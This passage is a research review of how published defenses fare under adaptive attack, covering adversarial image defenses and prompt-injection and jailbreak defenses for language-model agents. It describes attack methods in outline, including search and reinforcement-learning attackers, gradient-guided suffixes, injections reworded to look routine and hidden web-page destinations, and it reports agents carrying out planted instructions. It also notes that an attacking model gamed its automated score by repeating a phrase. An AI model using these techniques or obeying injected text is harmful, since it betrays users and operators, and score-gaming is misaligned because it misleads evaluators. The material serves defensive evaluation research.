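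The developers knew about the warning signs and checked one of them. Adversarial examples copied from another network fooled their models less often than white-box attacks did, which they saw as evidence against gradient masking. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a common type of image network, accuracy was 73.4% under the copied examples and 50.7% under the strongest white-box attack. But Tramèr and colleagues point out that copied examples usually work less than half the time, so they can't disprove a claim of about 50% accuracy under attack. The developers hadn't tried attacks that query the model directly, and they had run PGD for only 20 to 40 steps.

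Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD on k-WTA for 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the model's output along a random direction and saw short, flat stretches separated by jumps. To smooth these out, they averaged the gradients at 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image before each of 100 steps. k-WTA is not random, but averaging helps for much the same reason as in EOT.

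| Network | Test | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Developers' own | 52.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | AutoAttack | 18.50% |
| DenseNet-121 | Square Attack, 10 restarts, 500 images | 8.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | Square Attack, 30 restarts | 7.40% |
| ResNet-18 | Developers' own | 50.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Attack by Tramèr and colleagues | 0.16% |

RobustBench lists 7.40% as the best known figure. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a different network, so the table's figures, from 52.4% down to 0.16%, are not a single series. The measured gap is 45.0 points for DenseNet-121 and 49.8 for ResNet-18. The threat models match, since one group's radius of 0.031 and the other's of 8/255 differ by only a tenth of a color level. DenseNet-121 would probably lose more accuracy under the averaging attack, because it uses the same activation function as ResNet-18.

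The hand-built attack also needed far more computation. Averaging 20,000 gradients at each of 100 steps takes two million gradients per image, or about four million passes through the network, while AutoAttack needs at most about 9,700. The extra computation may therefore explain part of the difference between 18.50% and 0.16%, although running ordinary PGD for more steps would not have helped. k-WTA has since become a teaching example, and the SecML-Torch software tutorial *Defeating Noisy Gradients* shows how to break it using PGD with EOT.

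### Whether adaptive attacks can be automated

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated tool can evaluate every defense. They point out that for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. They also note that AutoAttack can't be applied directly to many of the 13 defenses, such as those that reject suspicious images. It had covered four of the 13, and it only partly broke two of those, which Tramèr and colleagues broke completely.

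The results for those four defenses are closer than this suggests:

| Defense | AutoAttack | Hand-built attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-WTA, different networks | 18.50% | 0.16% |
| New loss by Pang and colleagues | 0.00% | under 0.5% |
| Three networks by Pang and colleagues | 0.00% | 0% |
| ME-Net | 18.2% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 26.3% | 32% |

On the last model, the automated test gave the lower accuracy. The comparison is rough, because AutoAttack's ME-Net figures come from 1,000 images and the two groups may have used different versions of the model. For the three networks, AutoAttack also used twice the radius, which makes attacks easier. Still, the hand-built attack was clearly better only for k-WTA. Tramèr and colleagues were trying to show that the original tests were inadequate, and often stopped once they had. A hand-built re-test can therefore miss adversarial examples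 that a standard one would find, so it makes sense to run both and take the worst case for each image.

Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack, their fixed set of attacks, only as a minimum test, and RobustBench uses it only for the kinds of defense it suits. RobustBench's documentation, as reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms, describes AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary. Within those limits, other attacks have barely lowered the robust accuracy AutoAttack reports for ordinary adversarially trained models, although it overestimated the robust accuracy of the MeanSparse models by two or three points.

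The two sides therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest, since both accept that a fixed test can miss things and both want adaptive attacks for unusual defenses. It is still unclear how much of the design work a program can take over. The argument by Tramèr and colleagues applies to attacks fixed in advance and doesn't rule out a program that examines the defense before choosing an attack. The program by Yao and colleagues does this by searching over combinations of known techniques, and an AI agent that reads the defense's paper and code would go further. But such programs can only choose well if they can tell a robust model from a failed attack, which human testers have often got wrong.

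Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, describe a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defenses and others break them with adaptive attacks. They note that adversarial training has held up against these attacks but scales poorly to large models and protects only against the kinds of change used in training. An AutoAttack score is reasonable evidence for a new variant of adversarial training, but it is weak evidence for a defense that adds randomness, sudden jumps, a detector or a cleaning step until someone outside the development team has tried to break that particular defense.

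## Re-testing defenses for language models

By 2020, nearly all developers of image defenses were testing them with some kind of adaptive attack, but most developers of language-model defenses have gone back to static attacks. They run a published set of jailbreaks or injected instructions against the defended model and report the attack success rate. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that most reported rates for prompt injection still come from fixed sets like these.

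AgentDojo is a common test for agents, which are language models that use tools such as email or payment software. It gives the agent a user's request in a simulated office, chat, travel or banking system, and plants an instruction in data the agent will read. A program checks whether the agent carried out the planted instruction. The simulation responds to whatever the agent does, but the built-in attacks use the same wording against every defense.

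Even a simple defense can do well against attacks with fixed wording. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes firewalls that check the data passing between an agent and its tools. The firewalls achieved perfect security on all the public benchmarks, but a stronger attack in the same paper got past every existing defense.

### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested twelve published defenses with adaptive attacks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had worked on the hand-built re-tests of image defenses. They chose defenses of four kinds:

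- Prompting defenses change the text around the untrusted data. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data. RPO adds a prompt that its developers optimized against known jailbreaks.
- Training defenses fine-tune the model on examples of attacks. The three tested were circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign.
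- Filters are separate classifiers that block suspicious text. The four tested were Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Secret-knowledge defenses rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming data, and rejects the data if the key doesn't come back. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the second run makes any of the same tool calls as the first, MELON concludes that the data contained an injection.

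All the attacks used the same general loop. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores how close each came to the goal, and uses the best to revise its next proposals. PGD does much the same for images, but Nasr and colleagues found gradients unreliable for text. They mostly used either a search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, or reinforcement learning, which also updates the attacking model's weights. They adapted existing ideas to each defense and used more computation, but introduced no fundamentally new attack.

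They ran the search against eight of the twelve defenses, on 80 AgentDojo cases with up to 800 queries each. In the table, Meta SecAlign is a modified version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and all other rows use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defense | Kind | Success rate of the built-in attack | Success rate of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% |
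| Prompt sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% |

Meta SecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, 94 points below the 96% in the re-test. The two groups tested different cases, with 949 pairs of user task and planted instruction in *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) and 80 in the re-test. With 80 cases, the sampling error at 96% is about two points, so chance can't explain the gap.

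For the other seven defenses, the table compares two attacks run by the same team rather than a developer's figure with a re-test. Across all eight, the search raised the success rate by 62 to 91 points, with a median of about 73. It also raised the rate on the undefended model by 70 points, so part of each increase comes from the stronger attack rather than a failing defense.

Some of these defenses did little even against the built-in attack. Spotlighting lowered the attack's success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro only from 30% to 28%. Nasr and colleagues write that static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the prompting defenses. That figure matches their result for Spotlighting on Meta SecAlign, where the attack succeeded only 5% of the time even without the defense.

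PIGuard was the most resistant filter. Its 71% has a sampling error of about five points, so the difference from the other filters is probably real. But PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the Gemini 2.5 Pro agent completed, from 74% without a defense to 39%. Many of the injections that got past the filters looked like routine office messages, and a filter strict enough to block them would also block much legitimate text.

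MELON fails more often when the attacker knows how it works. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defense, so keeping the design secret would not have stopped most of these attacks. When the attacking model had a full description of MELON, it found injections that took effect only in the first of the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

### The four defenses attacked with reinforcement learning

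Nasr and colleagues attacked the remaining four defenses with reinforcement learning, following the test in each defense's original paper. Two of the defenses, RPO and circuit breakers, are meant to protect against jailbreaks and were tested on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The attack succeeded on 98% of the requests against RPO and 100% against circuit breakers. A gradient-based attack on RPO succeeded on 96%.

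In the test of StruQ, injected text had to make the model print a fixed phrase instead of doing its task, and the attack succeeded in every case tried. For Data Sentinel, the attacker had to get past the detector and make the model do a task other than the one assigned, such as detecting spam instead of judging a text's sentiment. The developers had reported that their detector missed almost no attacks. In the re-test, the attack got past it every time, and the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

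Stronger attacks defeated StruQ, Meta SecAlign and circuit breakers, which train models on attacks produced by simple rules and some optimization. Early adversarial training on images failed against stronger attacks in a similar way. It used precomputed or weak attacks instead of recomputing strong ones as the model learned.

Automated scoring can mislead attackers as well as defenders. During the attack on StruQ, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, without exposing any real weakness in the defense. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all successful attacks by hand.

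Like Tramèr and colleagues, they chose defenses to cover a range of techniques, so their results don't give a failure rate for published defenses in general. For each defense they picked the attack they thought most likely to work, and a different attack might have succeeded more often against PIGuard or Data Sentinel.

### People against the automated search

The same team held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections for AgentDojo tasks and could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defense.

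The competition and the automated search shared 29 scenarios, each combining a defense with a model. In every scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favors the participants, because up to several hundred people attempted each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

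For five of the defenses, the organizers also ran each challenge without the defense and recorded the share of submissions that succeeded. Only MELON lowered this share on most of the models tested. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, the share fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. The share was higher with PromptGuard than without it on five of six models, rising from 9.3% to 23.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The increase probably reflects who took part in each challenge and how often they resubmitted an attack that worked, since a filter that only blocks text is unlikely to make a model easier to attack.

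A defense can be unsafe even if only a small share of submissions succeed against it. Participants produced 69 successful injections against MELON, and a real attacker can reuse any one of them.

### Circuit breakers and the earlier human tests

Circuit breakers, which change a model's internal activations to make harmful output less likely, had done badly in an earlier test by human attackers. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested them along with two other training defenses and Cygnet, a closed model from Gray Swan AI that uses related techniques. Developers had reported that automated single-message attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against defenses of this type.

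Li and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, hired experienced testers to attack the models through a chat window. Each tester had 30 minutes per request to get a harmful answer, and a second tester tried again if the first had only partly succeeded. A reviewer and an automated classifier then checked the results. The testers succeeded against Cygnet on 70.4% of 240 HarmBench requests, whereas its developers had reported a 0% success rate for every attack they tried. On the three open models, the testers' success rates were 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than those of six automated attacks combined.

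These differences don't count as gaps in the sense used here, because the threat model changed. The original tests allowed one message, and about 92% of the testers' successful jailbreaks took more than one turn. In other ways the testers had less access than the automated attackers, some of which used the model's weights and gradients. Li and colleagues warn against comparing Cygnet's two figures directly.

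The later re-test by Nasr and colleagues is stronger evidence against circuit breakers. Their attack was also tested on HarmBench, but it worked by revising a single message, so its 100% success rate can't be due to longer conversations.

The human testers also found Cygnet easier to jailbreak than circuit breakers, although Cygnet had withstood automated attacks better. A ranking based on one set of automated attacks may therefore be wrong for human attackers, much as the reported ranking of image defenses changed under AutoAttack.

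### Eight agent defenses with full access to the model

Seven months before the twelve-defense study appeared, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) re-tested eight agent defenses in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. The defenses were three detectors, three prompting defenses, a paraphraser for incoming text, and adversarial fine-tuning. The attacker had full access to the agent and the defense, including the weights.

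The main attack was GCG, a gradient-guided method that finds a string of text to add to the planted instruction. The researchers changed its objective to suit each defense. When a detector protected the agent, the string had to evade the detector as well as make the agent follow the instruction.

Zhan and colleagues tested all eight defenses on an agent built on Vicuna-7B and six on an agent built on Llama 3 8B, using 100 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time in all 14 combinations. Adversarial fine-tuning had seemed to work well on the Vicuna agent, lowering the original attack's success rate from 56% to 12%. The original attack had succeeded only 9% of the time on the undefended Llama agent, but that isn't a fair baseline for the much stronger adaptive attacks.

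A detector from Protect AI caught 61% of the original injection attacks, but only 1% of the optimized attacks on the Vicuna agent and 10% of those on the Llama agent.

These results come from small models and from an attacker who can read their weights, which outsiders can't do with most commercial models. Zhan and colleagues also built or adapted the defenses themselves, so their results are less direct evidence about any developer's own system than the re-test of Meta SecAlign, which used the released model.

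### Smaller increases from weaker attacks in 2026

Several studies in 2026 re-tested some of the same defenses and found smaller increases in attack success. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defenses on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. For each defense, it compared the highest success rate among several static attacks with the highest among six adaptive ones. The average across defenses rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on Qwen3-4B, and by 11.5 points on Llama 3.1 8B.

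He and colleagues averaged the static attack results over 420 cases but, to save computation, averaged the adaptive ones over only 40, which they describe as a vulnerable subset. If those 40 were easier to attack than the rest, static attacks would also have done better on them, so part of the 20-point rise may come from the choice of cases. With 40 cases, the sampling error for a single defense is also about eight points.

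They say the defenses fail because most check whether text looks or behaves like an injection, but not whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request. An attacker can therefore pursue the same goal by rewording the text.

In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested how rewording alone affects attacks. They rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand so that each planted instruction looked like part of the agent's normal work. They kept the attacker's goal, the position of the text and the targeted tool the same.

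| Defense | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Meta SecAlign | 6.2% | 20.8% |
| PIGuard | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| TSGuard | 8.3% | 54.2% |

TSGuard, which checks an agent's actions as it works, was barely better than no defense with the new wording. Nobody had optimized these attacks against any of the three defenses, so the second column is another static test. A defense whose results change this much between two wordings of the same attacks has probably learned to recognize the wording.

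### AutoDojo

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) set out to build an adaptive test that anyone could repeat at low cost. Their program starts with existing injections and counts how often each one works against the defended agent. A language model reads the ranked results, suggests why some injections worked better, and writes a new one. The program scores the new injection the same way, and runs this cycle six times for each target.

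The simulated attacker has much less information than the attackers in the twelve-defense study. It isn't told which defense is active, and the only feedback it gets is how often an injection succeeded, not the agent's reasoning or a filter's scores. It also can't tailor an injection to one user's request, so a single text has to work across all the requests that lead the agent to read it.

These are the results for the prompting defenses and filters on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, over 389 AgentDojo cases:

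| Defense | Built-in attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder to ignore instructions in data | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |

AutoDojo did clearly better than the built-in attack against the last three filters. It did worse in three of the other rows because Ma and colleagues required every injection to be newly written. A real attacker could use the built-in attack when it worked better, so the higher figure in each row is the better estimate of the risk. Both attacks succeeded less than 9% of the time against four other defenses, which limit what the agent can do.

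The built-in attack therefore did not expose a serious weakness in the filters that looked strongest, while the weaker defenses already failed against it. The weakness varied by model. With PIGuard in place, AutoDojo's attack success rate was 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini but only 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5, which resisted nearly all the attacks even without a defense.

Ma and colleagues also compared requests that specify the action and all its details with open-ended ones, which have the agent follow whatever instructions a document contains. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases with fully specified requests and 54.2% of cases with open-ended ones, though the second figure is based on only 24 cases from four user requests. On a second benchmark with 12 open-ended requests, two of the three task groups showed the same pattern.

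Re-test results for the same filter can differ widely, so a single figure settles little. The attack success rate against PIGuard was 71% in the twelve-defense study, 33.3% with the attacks reworded by hand, and 28.0% with AutoDojo. The attackers had different budgets and feedback and targeted different models. All three studies still found PIGuard less robust than it had seemed under the original attacks.

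Other tests from 2026 support the general result. *ASPIRE* (2026), which describes another automated attack, reports average success rates of 42.0% to 51.0% on AgentDojo against the strongest defenses it tested. *MetaPI* (2026) and *PIArena* (2026) found that defenses that did well on earlier benchmarks had clear limits against attacks that adapted to them.

### Web agents and clarifying questions

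Some agents browse the web by looking at screenshots, so an attacker can hide an injection in a page's visible design. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues built 360 test pages based on ten real websites for *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026). Each page has a pop-up with an ordinary request, such as a sign-in notice, and a button that leads to a harmful destination not shown in the screenshot.

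The attacker knows how the defense works but has no access to its weights, and can revise the page for up to ten rounds. An attack counts as a full compromise only if the agent completes the harmful action, for example by downloading a file, before the defense raises an alarm. The average compromise rate was 91.87% across ten defense setups for agents that see only screenshots, and 91.99% across eleven setups for agents that can also read the page's elements.

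The hidden destinations make this test harder than earlier ones, in which the malicious request was usually visible on the page. A detector that looks for suspicious text in a screenshot has little to find. The results show that these defenses fail against a realistic attack, but they don't measure how far performance falls below the developers' own figures.

The benchmark *ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) changes when the injection reaches the agent. It has 728 scenarios based on AgentDojo tasks, each in two versions. In one, the agent gets a complete request and encounters the injection in ordinary tool data. In the other, the request lacks one necessary detail, so the agent has to ask the user for it, and the injection arrives with the answer. The task, the attacker's goal and the scoring are the same in both versions.

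| Model | Injection in tool data | Injection in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.8% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% | 35.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 63.1% |

Claude Opus 4.7's rate stayed near zero in both conditions. To find the cause of the increase on other models, Sehwag and colleagues also placed the injection in ordinary tool data after the agent had asked its question. That raised the rate on the Gemini models by only 2.3 to 5.0 points, so most of the increase on those models came from the channel that delivered the answer.

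ASPI adapts two simple defenses to agents that ask questions. On Gemini 3 Flash, a filter lowered the attack success rate from 35.7% to 27.0%, and restricting the available tools lowered it to 23.9%. These attacks were static, so an adaptive attacker might do better. The results show that a robustness figure measured with complete requests may not apply to an agent that asks questions. They don't measure how far any earlier claim falls when re-tested, because the attacker gains a new channel.

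### Who ran the re-tests

Researchers have a reason to make existing defenses look weak if they are promoting a rival one, and a reason to protect a defense they helped build.

| Re-test | Connection to the defenses |
|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Independent |
| Zhan and colleagues | Independent, but built or adapted the defenses themselves |
| Nasr and colleagues | Mostly independent, with ties to three of the twelve |
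| Zhang, Zhong and colleagues | Independent, with no defense of their own |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Tested their own adaptations of two simple defenses |
| Ma and colleagues | Helped write PIGuard, DRIFT and ROPE, three of the ten tested |
| He and colleagues | Propose a rival defense, RETA |
| Yang, Ou and colleagues | Propose a rival defense, CoDeL |

Some researchers in the twelve-defense study had ties to the defenses they tested, but these don't seem to have softened the results. Chawin Sitawarin had co-written StruQ, and Sander Schulhoff had written the guide to prompt sandwiching that the study cites. Several of the researchers worked at Google, which owns Model Armor. The attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time against each of these three defenses. Two of AutoDojo's developers had likewise helped create PIGuard, the filter whose attack success rate rose the most.

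The choice of defenses is a greater concern. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar systems, which plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted data. Five of the researchers had also co-written the CaMeL paper. They reasoned that attacks on such systems are bound to fail in most of the selected scenarios because the injected text can't change the plan. That is a sound technical reason, but it means the study's high attack success rates don't apply to these defenses. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) still described the resistance of such defenses to a strong adaptive attack as an open question.

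The two groups with rival defenses reported attack success rates against existing defenses well below those in the twelve-defense study, so rivalry can't be the main reason that re-tests find higher rates. Their claims about their own defenses deserve more caution because, like the 2% first reported for Meta SecAlign, they are developers' own figures. He and colleagues report average success rates of 2.92% and 3.75% for RETA on two models under six adaptive attacks, and Yang, Ou and colleagues report 4.2% for CoDeL.

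Developers can also run adaptive tests on their own defenses. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) attacked one of his own injection detectors using knowledge of its scoring rules, and the number of attacks it caught fell from 19 of 20 to none. A second detector in the same software also caught none of the 20 attacks designed to evade it, but the full set of detectors caught all 20. This result doesn't show how the full set would perform against attacks designed to evade all the detectors at once.

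## What the size of a language-model gap depends on

Three re-tests of the same filter, PIGuard, found attack success rates of 28.0%, 33.3% and 71%. An attack success rate depends on the defense, but also on how many tries the attacker gets, whether the testers count submissions or goals, how often the attack works without the defense, and who judges the result. If two papers differ on any of these, part of the gap between their rates may have nothing to do with the defense.

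### How the number of tries changes the rate

Suppose each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries as

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With a 1% chance per try, the chance that 100 tries all fail is $0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$, so the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Now suppose a defense lowers the chance per try from 1% to 0.1%:

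| Tries | Success without the defense | Success with the defense | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 8.6 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 53.9 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% | 36.8 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | under 0.1 |

The defense forces an attacker to make about ten times as many tries, and this effect stays the same however many tries a test allows. But the defense looks useless when the test allows one try, strong at 100 and useless again at 10,000.

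Real requests vary in difficulty. If 1% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, the success rate stays at 1% however often the attacker tries. A 1% success rate on a single try can therefore correspond to anything from 1% to 63% after 100 independent tries. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a small open model, without any jailbreak, and used a language model to classify the answers. It classified none as successes when each request got one answer, but found at least one success for 25 of the 50 requests when each got 100 answers.

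An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven browser agents on 1,024 tasks, using web pages that contained planted instructions. Most of these came from live websites. The first attempt used the original text. After each failure, language models studied the agent's behavior and rewrote the text, for up to 64 attempts in total. The third column below applies the formula to the first-attempt rate.

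| Agent | Original text | 64 independent tries at that rate | Up to 64 revised attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 31% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 31% | 95.41% |

Rewriting clearly helped against Kimi K2, where repetition alone would have given at most 31%. Claude Sonnet 5 did much better than the formula predicts, which suggests that a few of its tasks were easy to attack and most were very hard. The fixed text also ranked these two agents in the wrong order. These agents had no added defense, so the table shows the difference between two attacks rather than the failure of a published claim.

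In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had sixteen copies of a language model, in eight teams of two, search for an injection while sharing notes and their best results. Each copy could query the target 20 times, for a total of 320 queries per scenario. The strongest target, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted the attack in 87% of 100 scenarios when only the first 150 queries counted, and in 66% when all 320 did. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, had switched off the defenses that Google runs outside the model.

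The attacker's skill mattered as much as the number of queries. The attackers in that test were also copies of Gemini 4 Argon. When Kurakin and colleagues used six weaker models as attackers, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 96.7% to 100% of attacks within 150 queries. Experience also helped the attackers. With the same limit of 150 queries per scenario, a swarm attacking Gemini 3.8 Flash failed in 35% of scenarios when it started without any known strategies, but in only 5% when it could reuse successful strategies from earlier scenarios.

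A re-test with a small query budget can also miss much of a defense's weakness. In the twelve-defense study, Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 queries per case but usually needed far fewer. Their search beat PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 71% of cases, and half of those successes took 46 queries or fewer. If they had stopped at 46 queries, they would have reported a success rate of about 36%, close to the figures from the two weaker re-tests of PIGuard.

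### Submissions, goals and attackers

In the public competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, the success rate was the share of all submissions that worked. For MELON, which runs the agent a second time to detect injections, the results were as follows:

| Model | Without MELON | Relative change | With MELON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, extended reasoning | 11.1% | −96% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | −100% | 0.0% |
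| Gemini 2.5 Flash, extended reasoning | 5.0% | −58% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.7% | −89% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 2.3% | −52% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 1.9% | +26% | 2.4% |

In the first row, about one submission in nine succeeded without MELON and one in 250 with it, a 96% reduction in the success rate per submission. But if 500 people each made one independent submission against MELON, with a 0.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 87%. Without MELON, a success would be practically certain, so MELON would reduce the chance that anyone succeeds by about 13 percentage points.

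Which success rate to use depends on the harm. The rate for any attacker matters when one success is enough, as when an attacker wants a single dangerous answer or can reuse an injection against many users. The rate per submission is more useful for estimating how much work each success takes. On that model, MELON raised the work by a factor of about 28.

The rate per submission also depends on who takes part and what they are rewarded for. The competition awarded more points for shorter injections, so people who had found one that worked kept submitting new versions of it. Beginners and people who kept resending the same failed text lowered the rate.

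Testers must also decide what counts as a successful attack. Participants scored points only if the agent carried out the planted instruction and still finished the user's task. In their main results, Nasr and colleagues count every run in which the agent carried out the planted instruction, whether or not it finished the user's task.

### What the model resists without the defense

AgentDojo's built-in attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. This was true with each of seven defenses and also with none. A developer who added any of them to GPT-5 Mini and reported a 0% success rate would have shown nothing about the defense. The adaptive search gave a different picture:

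| Defense on GPT-5 Mini | Success rate of the search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 72% |
| Spotlighting | 47% | 76% |
| PIGuard | 49% | 54% |
| Model Armor | 56% | 61% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 69% | 75% |
| MELON | 71% | 66% |
| PromptGuard | 75% | 77% |
| Protect AI | 81% | 42% |

The 47% success rate against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting is still high, but it is 28 points below the undefended model's rate, and the agent completed no fewer of its ordinary tasks. With 80 cases, each figure has a sampling error of about five points, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless write that prompting defenses such as Spotlighting offer no improvement over the undefended model. Their other results support this claim, since the search succeeded 99% of the time against Spotlighting on the three other models they tested. They also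 ran the search only once per case and found that its results varied a lot between runs. Spotlighting therefore probably helps GPT-5 Mini somewhat, but this is weak evidence of how well it would work on another model.

A jailbreak test needs a second comparison, in which the model gets the same harmful requests in their original wording, with as many tries as the attack gets. When Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 each plain request 100 times, they got a harmful answer to 50% of the requests, according to the language-model judge. None of the eight published jailbreaks they tried on that model scored above 30% with the same judge, though the researchers collected far fewer answers per request for the jailbreaks. Without this comparison, a reader might credit a jailbreak with successes that came from asking repeatedly.

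### How the judge changes the rate

The eight jailbreaks also show how much measured success depends on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues scored each jailbreak's results in three ways. Keyword matching counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A trained classifier estimates how risky the answer is. A language model checks whether the answer refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

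| Attack, average over three models | Keyword matching | Classifier | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception, a nested fictional story | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |

The translation attack ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and last under the language-model judge. On Vicuna, one of the three models, 31 of the 50 answers the researchers reviewed only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counted these answers as successes because they contained no refusal. Neither the language model nor the classifier is always the stricter judge, since the classifier counted none of DeepInception's successes and the language model counted more than a third.

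The scoring methods disagreed similarly on the 100 answers to each plain request. The success rate was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the language model, while one of the researchers read the answers and put it at about 42%. The experiments covered only 50 requests and three small open models, and nobody had checked the language-model judge against independent human labels.

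Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, checked six automated judges against two sets of answers that people had already labeled, one with 400 answers and one with 330. The smaller set leaves out refusals, which makes it harder to judge. The best judge, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the answer deals with each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the larger set and 95.2% of the smaller one. Each set comes from the developers of one of the six judges, but JADES also came first on the set its developers had not made.

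A judge can mislabel many answers and still give a reasonable overall success rate. On the smaller set, people labeled 73 of the 330 answers as successful jailbreaks, or 22.1%. The judge from the JailbreakBench test suite had a precision of 64.7%, so about a third of the answers it counted as successes were failures. Its published scores imply that it counted about 85 successes, of which 30 were wrong, and missed 18 real ones. That gives a success rate of 25.8%, less than four points above the human-labeled rate, because the missed successes partly offset the false ones.

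Judges' errors cancel less when the attacker gets many tries, because one false success is enough to count a request as broken. JADES wrongly counted 3.9% of the failed answers in the smaller set as successes, the lowest rate of the six judges. If such errors were independent, a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail on 33% of requests after ten tries and 92% after 64. A re-test that allows many tries therefore needs people to check the successes, as Nasr and colleagues did.

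The judge's error rate can also change from one set of answers to another. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with eleven jailbreaks. Its judge rated 11.08% of answers to plain requests and 18.65% of answers to jailbreaks as unsafe. On 859 answers that people had labeled, the judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At that rate, it would flag 37.9% of answers even if all of them were safe. The benchmark's unsafe rates are far lower, so the judge must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe answers there, perhaps because more of them were simple refusals. Nobody can therefore use the published error rates to correct the scores.

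Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell whether these models recognized the jailbreaks, failed to understand them, or gave disguised answers that the judge couldn't read.

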